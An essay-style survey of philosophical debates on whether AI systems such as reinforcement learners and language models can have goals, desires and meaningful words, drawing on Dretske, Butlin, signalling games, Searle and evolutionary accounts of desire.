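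Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality through learning, though it could not have any when it was first made. Yet in 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence must be learned and nothing artificial is learned. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske knew about artificial neural networks that learn. Perhaps Dretske meant that intelligence a machine had learned would no longer count as artificial.

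### From the thermostat to the game player

The thermostat fails Dretske's conditions, because engineers connected its metal strip to the heating and it has learned nothing.

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, does better because it meets all three conditions. During training, it received a picture and assigned probabilities to 1,000 categories. An algorithm then compared these with the correct label and adjusted the network to give the correct category a higher probability next time. Eventually, some pattern of activity inside the network correlated with pictures of pandas and produced the answer "panda". Training preserved the link between the pattern and the answer because the pattern correlated with pandas. The pattern also has a selected function, so if a badger sets it off, the network has made a mistake by a standard that comes from its training.

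Butlin thinks it is nevertheless wrong to call AlexNet an agent. Classifying pictures is its function, as pumping is the function of a heart, and hearts have no goals. He therefore adds to Dretske's theory. For Butlin, something is an agent if and only if:

- it has learned to give different outputs for different inputs, at least in some cases; and
- that learning process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how outputs change later inputs, and works to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

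AlexNet fails the second condition. Its answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next, and its training would not account for such an effect if it existed.

DQN, a reinforcement learner that reached human-level performance on Atari video games, meets both. It receives the pixels on the screen, chooses among the moves a player could make with a joystick, and gets the change in score as its reward. Nobody tells it which move was correct. Instead, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it shifts that estimate in the direction of this error:

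R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the machine has just received, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation.

Suppose a game has a fork. Going left earns 1 point and ends the game, while going right earns nothing but leads to a chest worth 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by half the error. When it first opens the chest, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the chest rises to 5. The next time it goes right at the fork, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for going right rises to 2.25. Its estimate for going left never exceeds 1. The program now prefers to go right because that leads to the chest, even though going left earns more immediately. This is instrumental behaviour, and Butlin thinks we can explain it only by attributing a goal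 to the whole system.

His criterion excludes some systems that look purposeful. A robot that follows an efficient route through a maze is not an agent if a programmer gave it the route. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. But a reinforcement learner remains an agent after its developers stop training it, because the earlier learning still explains what it does.

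Fodor objected that Dretske's theory needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can misrepresent, and he doubted that such a line exists. Many AI systems have something like it at the point when developers fix the parameters.

Butlin's notion of a goal is minimal, and he notes that it does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) makes the stronger claim that systems that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals. Dung objects that such systems only calculate which action has the best outcome. He thinks acting for reasons may also require being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them.

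### Language models and language agents

The first phase of a language model's training resembles AlexNet's. There is a correct next word, and the model's guess does not affect the text it sees next. In use, each word the model produces becomes part of its next input, so choosing words for the sake of later ones would help. But the first phase of training does not reward this, and Butlin concluded in 2022 that models with no further training are not agents. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) similarly reports that this phase seems to give a model only the function of predicting words and no function directed at things in the world.

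Further training by reinforcement may give a model a goal of its own. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that training on human feedback directs a model towards norms such as honesty and helpfulness, which go beyond predicting the next word. But it is hard to say what this training selects for. Developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to score well with it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers the view that an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour. Being helpful, seeming helpful to raters and scoring highly with the reward model usually went together during training, so any of the three might count as success for the model's behaviour. The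 same problem arises with the toad, because flies and small dark moving things usually went together in its ancestors' ponds. We might therefore have good reason to think that training gave a model a goal without being able to say which one.

Butlin has since considered chatbots and language agents in more detail. According to Sorbonne Université's slides, he reaches these verdicts:

- **A chatbot with no further training** is a borderline case. It depends on whether what the model picks up during a conversation amounts to systematic learning.
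- **A chatbot trained on human feedback** is an agent, because it has learned to choose words for what they contribute to a good response. But this training rewards single responses and not whole conversations.
- **The Smallville characters** are agents, because their memories and periodic reflection let them learn which actions serve their listed goals.
- **Reflexion**, a language agent that evaluates its own attempts at a task, is the clearest case, since its designers built it to find and use information about what works.

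The reservation about single responses would not apply to a model trained on tasks with many steps, where an early action affects what the model can do later.

Butlin still denies that the Smallville characters have desires, partly because he doubts that they engage in practical reasoning. The slides treat this as an empirical question about the language model inside each character. Training may have given the model the function of responding to a stated goal with actions that serve it, or the model may only have learned to imitate people who pursue goals. Researchers who study the internal workings of models might be able to tell which is true. By contrast, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it hard to deny that language agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense, as internal representations that cause behaviour in the right way. A language agent stores its goals as English sentences,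 and those sentences affect what it does. They concede that this may not convince someone who thinks a mind must work internally much as a human one does.

### The man from the swamp

These theories make history essential to having a goal, an idea tested by the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment. Molecules in a swamp come together by chance to form a perfect replica of a living adult. This replica, Swampman, walks, talks and reaches for a glass of water when his throat is dry. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so if functions come only from selection and learning, his states have no functions. Millikan's theory therefore implies that he has no beliefs or desires.

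*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls this an arguably bad result. Butlin accepts the parallel conclusion that Swampman would not immediately be an agent, but he thinks systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. Swampman would start to qualify once he had learned, say, where to find the nearest stream.

Suppose engineers record what the game-playing program DQN does in every situation, then use supervised learning to train another network to copy it. The copy plays just as well, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. DQN goes right at a fork because it learned from the results of going right, whereas the copy goes right because that was the answer in its training data. This distinction will seem pointless to anyone who uses "goal" mainly to predict behaviour, since both programs will do the same thing in every game, but it makes more sense to someone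 who wants to know why each program came to behave as it does.

Swampman is also a problem for the evolutionary argument. If he wants the water, a creature can have desires without any history, so a computer's lack of ancestors doesn't show that it can't want anything. If he doesn't want it, because desires require a history of selection or learning, then many machines have at least some history of that kind. A defender of the argument could insist that only biological selection counts, but Swampman's case doesn't support that, because he lacks every kind of history.

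### Who benefits from the training

A better reason to doubt that training gives a machine goals of its own might be that natural selection preserves what helps organisms survive and reproduce, whereas training preserves what suits the trainers. A model's dispositions would then have functions only as a corkscrew does, by serving the purposes of the people who made it.

Dennett's survival robot answers part of this charge, since on Dawkins's account genes are the main beneficiaries of our own design. The trainer's reasons can also differ from the learner's. A circus trainer gives a seal a fish for balancing a ball because the act sells tickets, but the seal learns the trick because of the fish. Similarly, DQN's dispositions persisted because they raised the score, whatever its developers hoped to gain. But the fish would feed the seal even if nobody used it as a reward, whereas the score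 has no comparable benefit for DQN. The charge therefore has some force against the claim that machines have *interests*, but much less against the claim that they have goals.

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin responds to the related claim that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests needed for experiences that feel good or bad. He notes that animals have such experiences in connection with external events, such as reproduction, and that a non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind these experiences. He argues that because conscious experience depends on what happens inside a system, not being alive should not rule it out.

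This fits a little awkwardly with his account of goals. Swampman's insides are exactly like ours, so by this reasoning he would feel thirsty from the start, but he would not be pursuing a goal when he drank. The two claims are consistent, but someone who accepts both must explain why feelings depend only on a system's present state while goals depend on its past. One possible explanation is that a goal includes a standard of success, which has to come from somewhere. *Does anything matter to an LLM?* treats success and failure as the minimum that a naturalistic theory of meaning needs, and asks whether language models evaluate their own actions in these terms. AlexNet does not, since it can misclassify a picture without treating the result as a failure.

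### Parts with something at stake

*Desire homuncularism* suggests that real caring requires parts that themselves care, in simpler ways, and that machines lack such parts. The title refers to the homunculus, an imaginary little person inside the head. The paper takes the idea that parts must care from Dennett, who changed his mind late in his career about what a mind has to be made of, and from Terrence Deacon, whose work influenced Dennett.

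*Desire homuncularism* holds that the parts of a genuine mind make up its goals rather than merely serving them. One argument for this view likens such a mind to a volunteer club rather than a corporation. A corporation still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but a club's goals shift when it gains or loses members, because they come from what the members want.

Another argument is that such goals are harder to fake. Someone could satisfy a corporation's single aim by altering a spreadsheet, but they would have to fool every member to fool the club. AlphaGo's desire to win, if we call it that, is like the corporation's aim for profit, because many states of the world would satisfy it. Training on human feedback gives some support to the same comparison for language models, because the reward model reduces everything people like about an answer to a single score.

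These arguments show that goals can be more or less closely tied to a system's parts and to the world. They don't show that a system with a simple goal cannot care about it, and a person with one overriding obsession seems to care a great deal. It is also unclear where caring begins, because if every part that cares needs smaller parts that care, the series never ends. Deacon ends it with physical processes that each keep the other from running down as fast as it would alone. This returns to the argument from life, and to the doubt about whether staying in existence is enough for caring.

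*Desire homuncularism* does not exclude machines in principle, because something non-living could have parts organised in this way. But if it is correct, Dennett's survival robot might not care about its mission. An ordinary robot's motors and circuits have nothing at stake, so on this view it would not really care about anything, even if it had built itself.

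## Whether a machine's words mean anything

A machine that cares about nothing might still produce words that mean something, as an encyclopedia does. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true of a language model, which writes sentences that nobody has written before. They disagree mainly about whether words can have meaning without somebody intending it.

### How a code can arise without anyone intending it

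Vervet monkeys have one alarm call for leopards and another for eagles. They run up a tree when they hear the leopard call and take cover in the bushes when they hear the eagle call. They never explicitly agreed on this code. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis used what is now called a signalling game to explain how such a code can remain stable. Brian Skyrms later showed how a code could arise among creatures that cannot reason about each other.

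The simplest version has two states, two signals and two acts:

- The predator is a leopard or an eagle, with equal probability.
- The sender sees which it is, and barks or chirps.
- The receiver hears the signal but does not see the predator, and climbs or hides.
- Both players get 1 if the receiver climbs for a leopard or hides for an eagle. Otherwise both get 0.

Neither signal means anything at the start. The players' average payoffs depend on how their habits fit together:

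| | Receiver climbs at a bark, hides at a chirp | Receiver hides at a bark, climbs at a chirp | Receiver always climbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender barks for leopards, chirps for eagles | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Sender chirps for leopards, barks for eagles | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Sender always barks | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs of habits earn the full payoff of 1, and they differ only in which signal goes with which situation. Once both players have settled on either code, neither can gain by changing alone. If the sender starts barking at everything, the payoff drops to ½, and if the sender swaps the signals, it drops to 0. The same is true of the receiver, so the code lasts even though nobody enforces it.

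Natural selection can produce a code like this. Suppose every animal in a large population plays both roles and inherits one of the two codes. An animal scores 1 when it meets another with the same code and 0 otherwise. Only chance decides which code becomes more common at first. If 60% of the population has the first code, those animals average 0.6 and the others 0.4. The first group then leaves more offspring, which increases its majority and therefore its advantage.

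A population with no code can still develop one. If everyone always barks and always climbs, they average ½. An animal that would hide at a chirp does no worse than the rest, because nobody chirps, so such animals can become common by luck. A sender who chirps for eagles then does better than ½, and a code can spread. *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) reports that standard models of large, randomly mixing populations always end with one of the two codes. The result is less certain if leopards are much more common than eagles, because always climbing then does almost as well as having a code.

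Learning can do the same within one lifetime. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes this learning with urns. The sender has a leopard urn and an eagle urn, each containing one "bark" ball and one "chirp" ball. The receiver has an urn for each signal, each containing one "climb" ball and one "hide" ball. In each round, the players draw from the relevant urns, do what the balls indicate and put them back. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the kind just drawn.

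Suppose that in the first round a leopard appears, the sender barks and the receiver climbs. The next time a leopard appears, the probability of success is (⅔ × ⅔) + (⅓ × ½), or about 61%, up from 50%. The first round also changes the odds for eagles. The receiver now hides only a third of the time after a bark, but still half the time after a chirp. Chirping for eagles will therefore succeed more often, and the eagle urn will tend to fill with "chirp" balls. In 2009 Skyrms and three mathematicians proved that in this simple game the urns lead to one of the two codes with probability 1 in the long run.

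*Spontaneous emergence of groups* reports a simulation in which agents learned in a similar way but also learned whom to play with. Some groups settled on a code that all their members shared. Others found a solution that does not exist in a randomly mixing population. One kind of agent used one code to send signals and another to interpret them, and its partners did the reverse. Partners of different kinds understand each other perfectly and get a payoff of 1 whichever of them sends the signal, but two agents of the same kind misunderstand each other and get 0. These mixed groups were stable as long as the agents kept to the right partners. So agents can communicate successfully without sharing a code. However, the agents had only two things to signal about, and the programmers supplied the signals, the acts and the payoffs, so this is far from a language.

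The bark could be translated as "leopard" or "climb!", because nothing in the game determines whether it is a report or an order. Unlike people who share a language, the players also don't need to know that they share a code. Still, the bark correlates with leopards, and the habit of barking persists because of that correlation, which is what theories of selected function require for a state to be about something. Since the urns have no desires, a basic kind of meaning doesn't require desire, although it does require payoffs that make successful exchanges more likely to happen again.

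### The case that a model's words are meaningless

Language models learned human language, so they did not have to build a code of their own. The best-known reason to doubt that this is enough for their words to mean anything comes from John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man who knows no Chinese alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the answers the rules prescribe and passes them back, and the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that the man does not understand Chinese, and that a computer does not understand anything just by running a program.

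Even if Searle was right about understanding, the notes that leave the room might mean something in Chinese. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the reverse case, in which a person who speaks no French reads French sentences aloud phonetically. She obviously has a mind, but we can still ask whether the sentences mean anything when she says them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a speaker's intentions are needed to determine what words literally mean on a given occasion, and that language models have no such intentions. In their main example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that is what she means. Most of us would still judge that she said something false, so what she intended must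 help to determine what she said.

They think the point applies to all words. A "boot" is part of a car in Britain but only footwear in Canada, so what Sita means by the word depends on which variety of English she intends to speak. The same sounds could also belong to any number of possible languages, so something has to connect her use of them with English. These intentions need not be conscious. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the sports equipment, and it is enough that the concept in her belief explains why she spoke.

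Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack even this much:

- Software first cuts the text into common strings of characters, and these often do not match words or other units of meaning.
- The string "bat" gets the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and it has no way of registering that its data are language.
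- Training aims at predicting the next string, so any intentions a model had would be intentions to predict strings.

The point about "bat" holds only at the model's input. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer of the network then revises a word's numbers based on the words before it, so "bat" soon has different numbers after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. That difference can affect what the model writes next, which is roughly the role Sita's two concepts play for her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that these numbers track only which words go together and have nothing to do with bats.

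### What goes on inside a model

Goldstein and Levinstein disagree and argue that language models meet five conditions taken from the main theories of mental representation. The conditions are that a model's internal states carry information about the world, cause its behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

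Their main example is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7%. The probe might have worked out the board for itself, so the researchers also altered the activity that seemed to represent a square. The model's predicted moves changed as if the board had changed. The model also did equally well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training.

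Another study gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, a few examples matching the names of reddish colours to numerical colour values. GPT-3 could then predict the values for blues. Its colour concepts were evidently related to one another in roughly the right way, although it had never seen a colour.

However, the Othello model may rely partly on thousands of separate rules of thumb, and tests of other models have found incoherent maps of city streets. Goldstein and Levinstein also admit that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, so keeping track of the board falls short of understanding physical objects. Even so, the experiments make it hard to maintain that a model trained on strings can represent only strings.

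An intention needs more than representation, because a speaker who intends to tell us about a bat is trying to get something across. Goldstein and Levinstein are much more guarded about whether models have intentions. They think the most serious obstacle is that models behave differently when someone rewords a question, and they suggest two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own goals, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. The second reply is risky, since almost any inconsistency could count as an attempt to please somebody.

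AI agents that write software provide better evidence, because they break a task into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that each session typically starts with no memory of earlier ones, and that training, developers' instructions and users' requests may push an agent towards conflicting behaviour.

### Meaning without intentions

A model's words might have meaning even if the model intends nothing. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first develop this idea in defense of the view that language models are like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written. Suppose a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because it traces back to a name that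 an author wrote.

New sentences are harder to explain. A program that picks single words at random from human writing might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would have its usual meaning, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence as a whole would have none, just as if the wind had blown sand into that shape. A program that replaces the name in a human sentence with another name might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but seems meaningful. They suggest that the second sentence has meaning because the program that produced it reliably preserves the structure of the original.

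They think language models reliably preserve something broader, which they call intelligibility. A text is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. Whether a model produces sensible text or gibberish depends on which it was trained on. On this account, a new sentence gets both the meanings of its words and what binds them together from human writing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, but deny that models preserve it. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and statistical patterns as English, but whose words mean wildly different things. A model trained on that community's writing would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English, and produce the same output. They conclude that models respond to statistics, not meaning. But the same reasoning seems to imply that photocopiers don't preserve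 meaning either. A photocopier would produce identical copies of an English page and its counterpart from the other community, yet each copy would still mean what its original meant. If meaning depends on where words came from, we shouldn't expect to find it in the model's parameters.

When we interpret a model's output, they say, we pretend that a competent speaker produced it, and so give it an "ersatz meaning". Asked whether any mammals can fly, a model might answer that a bat can. We take "bat" to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and false. This explains how people can learn from text that has no meaning of its own. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call a similar tendency to read a mind into fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", after our habit of seeing faces in clouds. The tendency is real,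 but it doesn't show that the text is meaningless, because we would read a photocopied letter in the same way, and the letter does mean something.

People also borrow words from one another without knowing much about what the words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example adapted from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, when in fact Gödel did. She knows nothing else about Peano, yet when she repeats the claim, she says something false about him. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that models can refer in the same way, because they learned their words from people who used them meaningfully.

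Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with the philosopher Saul Kripke's point that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I am no longer referring to the emperor. This example shows that a new intention can break the name's link to the emperor, but not that the link fails when the speaker has no intention either way. Still, few people would say that a parrot squawking "Napoleon" is talking about the emperor, even though it doesn't intend to use the name for anything else.

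In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argues that the debate has relied on the wrong theories. Most contributors ask whether a model's internal states are about the world. Grindrod shares Butlin's doubt that learning to predict words is enough for that, but he finds it odd that a little further training should make the difference, because models produce impressive text without it. (Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning.) He thinks we should instead ask what makes someone a user of a public language, since such a language exists before any particular user does.

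Among other theories, Grindrod applies Ruth Millikan's account of language, which explains the function of words somewhat as she explains the function of hearts. People go on using the word "rain" because, often enough, it directs a hearer's attention to rain in a way that suits both speaker and hearer. A new use of the word inherits this function by descending from earlier uses, whatever the new user has in mind, and a model's use of "rain" descends from ours. Freire and colleagues object that this does not show that models intentionally connect their words with the world. That seems true, but Grindrod argues that a word can keep its public meaning without each user making that connection.

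Millikan's theory still involves motives. Speakers and hearers must have benefited from talking about rain, or the word would have died out, just as the bark became a signal only because it brought benefits. But the benefit can go to the community that keeps the language in use, and a newcomer need not share it.

### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald think this kind of inheritance doesn't easily explain how invented names refer. They asked GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT, to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for them and describe their life. It produced the name "Marion Starlight" for someone who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If nobody had used it for him before, as the task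 requires, it can't have inherited that reference from the training data. In a purer version, a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist until it drew them.

Perhaps the reference comes from some other human intention. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rate a model's answers.** But models without that training also produce text that seems meaningful, and could probably do the task well enough.
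- **The model's makers.** A thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But one team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model could refer.
- **The user who asks for the name.** But the same request might reach the model by chance, from a program that generates random prompts.
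- **The reader.** This is the most promising candidate, but it may be too generous. If a frog evolved to make a croak that sounded like "rain" on nights before wet days, we could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not be speaking English.

If the model itself had beliefs, desires and intentions, there would be no puzzle, because it could name Robespierre just as a novelist could. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models may pass a test like Dennett's, which credits a system with these states if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. The explanation must be accurate, cover many situations and be easy to use. Gravity already explains why an apple falls, so crediting the apple with a "desire" to fall adds nothing, but nobody can predict a language model's answers from a full description of its parameters. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that invented names are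 some evidence that models have desires, in a sense that requires neither consciousness nor much intelligence.

The evidence is weak because it depends on us being sure that the name refers to someone. Many people will have no firm opinion about whether "Marion Starlight" does, especially in the random-prompt case. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the view that most model text has inherited meaning and that invented names have none. One of the theories Grindrod uses, from the philosopher Gareth Evans, fits that view quite well. Evans distinguished people who sustain the practice of using a name, typically because they know its bearer, from those who merely pick up the name from them. On Grindrod's reading, language models can use names meaningfully but cannot sustain the practice of using them.

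### Where meaning needs a motive

Each side can be right about one kind of meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. If a guest says "It's cold in here" to get the host to close a window, the sentence means, by convention, that the room is cold. It is also a request only because the guest wants the window closed and intends the host to realise this.

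If inheritance works as Lederman and Mahowald or Grindrod describe, a machine without desires could produce the sentence "It's cold in here", and the sentence would have its usual meaning. But the machine could not hint, lie or be sarcastic, because these depend on what a speaker is trying to do. Sita's bat is an intermediate case. Where convention allows two meanings and the surrounding text doesn't make clear which applies, a machine without intentions may have produced a sentence with no definite meaning. These limits fall well short of showing that everything a model writes is meaningless.

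For the evolutionary argument, this suggests that the history behind shared words may not have to be the machine's own. A language model can learn words that people developed for their own purposes, much as a child does, without having been there when those words proved useful. But learning the words does not give it those purposes. A model's statement "I want to help you" can therefore be false even when its words mean exactly what they would mean if a person said them.

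## Why natural selection would build desires

The purposes that people express in language grew out of the desires of animals that had no language, but it isn't obvious why those animals had desires. Reflexes are quick and use few resources. Natural selection could have given animals a large stock of them and nothing else, so the evolutionary argument needs an account of what a creature gains by wanting things.

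### When a reflex is enough

Godfrey-Smith gives a general answer in *Naturalism and teleology*, the opening chapter of his 1996 book on the mind. His environmental complexity thesis is that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity, meaning variation that matters to the organism. Two kinds of berry that look alike, one of them poisonous, make a wood more complex for a bird that eats berries, but not for an owl. The thesis does not imply that every animal will evolve a clever brain, because brains use energy and are worth having only where the benefit of better-timed behaviour outweighs the energy they use.

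The philosopher Kim Sterelny built on this thesis in his 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World*. He begins with what he calls a detection system, in which a single cue triggers a specific response. A cockroach has hairs that register moving air, and a puff of air makes it run. It doesn't have to work out what caused the puff, because toads cause puffs when they strike, often enough to make running worthwhile. Browne gives another example in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to oleic acid, which ant corpses produce as they decay.

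Detection systems work well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where simple cues reliably indicate the things that matter. They do worse when one cue can mean several things, and worse still when other organisms exploit these systems. For example, some predators lure fireflies by copying the flashes of a mate.

Sterelny describes two ways to improve a detection system. One is to use several cues together. Cuckoos lay eggs in reed warblers' nests, and these eggs look much like the warblers' own. A warbler deciding whether to throw an egg out is sensitive to its size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been nearby. The other is to have several possible responses to the same thing. A vervet monkey that sees an eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert. Sterelny thinks an animal with both improvements has something like beliefs, because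 it has internal states that track the world without each being tied to one action.

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, points out that the monkey might have separate reflexes for an eagle overhead and an eagle far away. He suggests that a better test for a belief-like state is whether it leads to different actions when the animal has different motives. An animal that sees a fruit tree might shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry. On this view, beliefs are of little use unless something determines which action the animal takes. That might be a desire, but Sterelny thinks that in most animals a drive is enough.

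### Whether drives are enough

Sterelny distinguishes an animal's external environment from its internal one. A predator gains by deceiving its prey, but selection does not favour false signals from an animal's stomach to its brain, because both depend on the same animal's reproductive success. Signals of need should therefore be honest, and selection should make them clearer over time. If thirst reliably shows that the body is short of water, it can trigger drinking directly. When several drives are active at once, a built-in order of priority can determine which one the animal acts on. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks instead of on thirst.

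He does think that representing goals has advantages, particularly for a creature that can do many different things or whose needs change. But he suspects that only our own lineage and perhaps a few others evolved this ability, and only incompletely. (He calls these goal-representing states "preferences", but they are closer to what this debate usually calls desires.)

Papineau doubts that the line between drives and desires is so clear. Sterelny treats the ability to learn new wants as a mark of desire, but many birds and mammals have this ability. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value the landmark itself, and will learn new behaviour to reach it. The effect wears off if the food stops coming. Papineau thinks humans want more kinds of things than other animals because we can represent more kinds of things, and that our motives work in much the same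 way as theirs.

Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, challenges the claim that internal signals are so clear. Even an honest signal can be ambiguous. Artificial sweeteners activate receptors whose function is to detect sugar, but give the body no energy. Temperature is also hard to read. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors, so the brain must combine many uneven readings to register whether the body is cold.

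These examples show that an animal may need to track its own condition carefully, but what it detects could still feed into a drive. Spurrett's other objection is more damaging. Even an animal with perfect information about its needs might not know what to do, just as a chess player can see the whole board and not know which move to make, because there are often several ways to meet a need. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and each option has its own drawbacks.

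### Ten cues and a thousand situations

Desires may also save memory. Schulz (2013), in *The benefits of rule following*, argues that an organism with desires can consult an explicit rule about what it ought to do, so it doesn't have to memorise a large set of connections between situations and actions.

Suppose a rat can register ten cues, such as thirst, hunger, the smell of a cat, and darkness, each either present or absent. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations. A rat with a separate reflex for each situation would need 1,024 connections, and an eleventh cue would double the number to 2,048. A single rule such as "get to water" could cover every situation in which the rat is thirsty and nothing else is more pressing, provided the rat can work out where the water is.

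Working out what to do from a rule takes time, which is one reason a rule is not always better. A cockroach that took that time when a predator approached might get eaten. Schulz claims only that desires can be adaptive, depending on the case.

An animal can also save memory by storing values that rank its actions. Suppose the rat can go to a stream with berries on its bank or stay where it is. Going is worth 5 if the rat is thirsty and another 3 if it is hungry, but 6 less if it smells a cat. Staying is always worth 1.

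| The rat's situation | Going to the stream | Staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty, no cat | 5 | 1 | Go |
| Thirsty, cat nearby | 5 − 6 = −1 | 1 | Stay |
| Hungry, cat nearby | 3 − 6 = −3 | 1 | Stay |
| Thirsty and hungry, cat nearby | 5 + 3 − 6 = 2 | 1 | Go |

These four numbers determine what the rat does in all eight combinations of the three cues. With ten cues, it would need 11 numbers, ten for the stream and one for staying, instead of 1,024. An eleventh cue would add only one number. The saving is this large only if the effects simply add up. If the smell of a cat mattered only after dark, for example, the rat would need an extra number for that combination.

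The comparison also makes reflexes look slightly worse than they are, because no animal needs a different response to every situation. A cockroach runs from a puff of air whether or not it is hungry. A fixed order of drives also needs little machinery, but whichever drive comes first, the rat will get at least one row of the table wrong. If fear always comes first, the rat stays put in the last row, where food and water together were worth the risk. If thirst always comes first, it goes to the stream in the second row, and if hunger always comes first, it goes there in the third.

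### One currency for different costs

*The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) gives a central place to this weakness of fixed priorities. It argues that preferences evolved because they help an animal choose efficiently between actions whose drawbacks and benefits are of different kinds. Going to the stream takes energy and time and risks meeting a cat, but it may bring water, food or a mate. An animal that put any gain in safety ahead of any amount of water would go thirsty to avoid a trivial danger.

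To compare such options, an animal needs a common measure. Spurrett thinks preferences represent value on an abstract scale, which economists call utility. Calories wouldn't work as the measure, because sometimes water or time is in short supply instead. Spurrett notes that people who aren't poor are more likely to be short of time than money when they buy groceries.

There is some evidence that brains do this. In experiments by Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher, monkeys looked at one of two targets to earn juice. Before their eyes moved, the activity of the neurons for each target varied with how much juice the monkeys could expect from it. Later work found that neurons involved in eye movements also responded to the value of social rewards. These findings are consistent with a common scale, but they don't show that a single scale governs everything an animal does. Spurrett himself expects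 a messier system, in which an animal ranks its foods carefully but switches from feeding to fleeing once danger passes some threshold.

The three accounts partly answer different questions. Spurrett's preferences are simpler than desires. The rat ranks going to the stream above staying, but nothing in its numbers represents *drinking* as the outcome to bring about. Spurrett therefore explains how something like a desire could have started. Sterelny and Schulz ask why an animal would go beyond rankings and consult a goal or a rule. An animal might well combine a reflex for sudden danger, rankings for everyday choices, and a few goals for journeys to places it can't see.

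### Whether preferences came before beliefs

Spurrett argues in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* that beliefs and desires need not have evolved together, even though I go to the kitchen for a biscuit only if I want one and believe there are some there. Useful things can appear before the things they work with. For example, someone patented a process for storing food in tin cans over forty years before anyone patented a general-purpose tin opener.

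He argues that preferences could have come first. His main evidence is a kind of computer program called a "model-free" reinforcement learner, which learns the value of actions without learning what they lead to. The game player in the earlier example was one of these, since it came to prefer going right at the fork without having a map that showed the chest. Such programs can solve some problems well, so a system of preferences can be useful without anything like beliefs.

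This matters to the question of whether machines can want things. Spurrett is explaining how animals evolved, but his proof that preferences can work alone comes from machines that have them. He would not call these preferences desires. Still, if he is right, a machine can have the simplest forerunner of desire without any evolutionary history.

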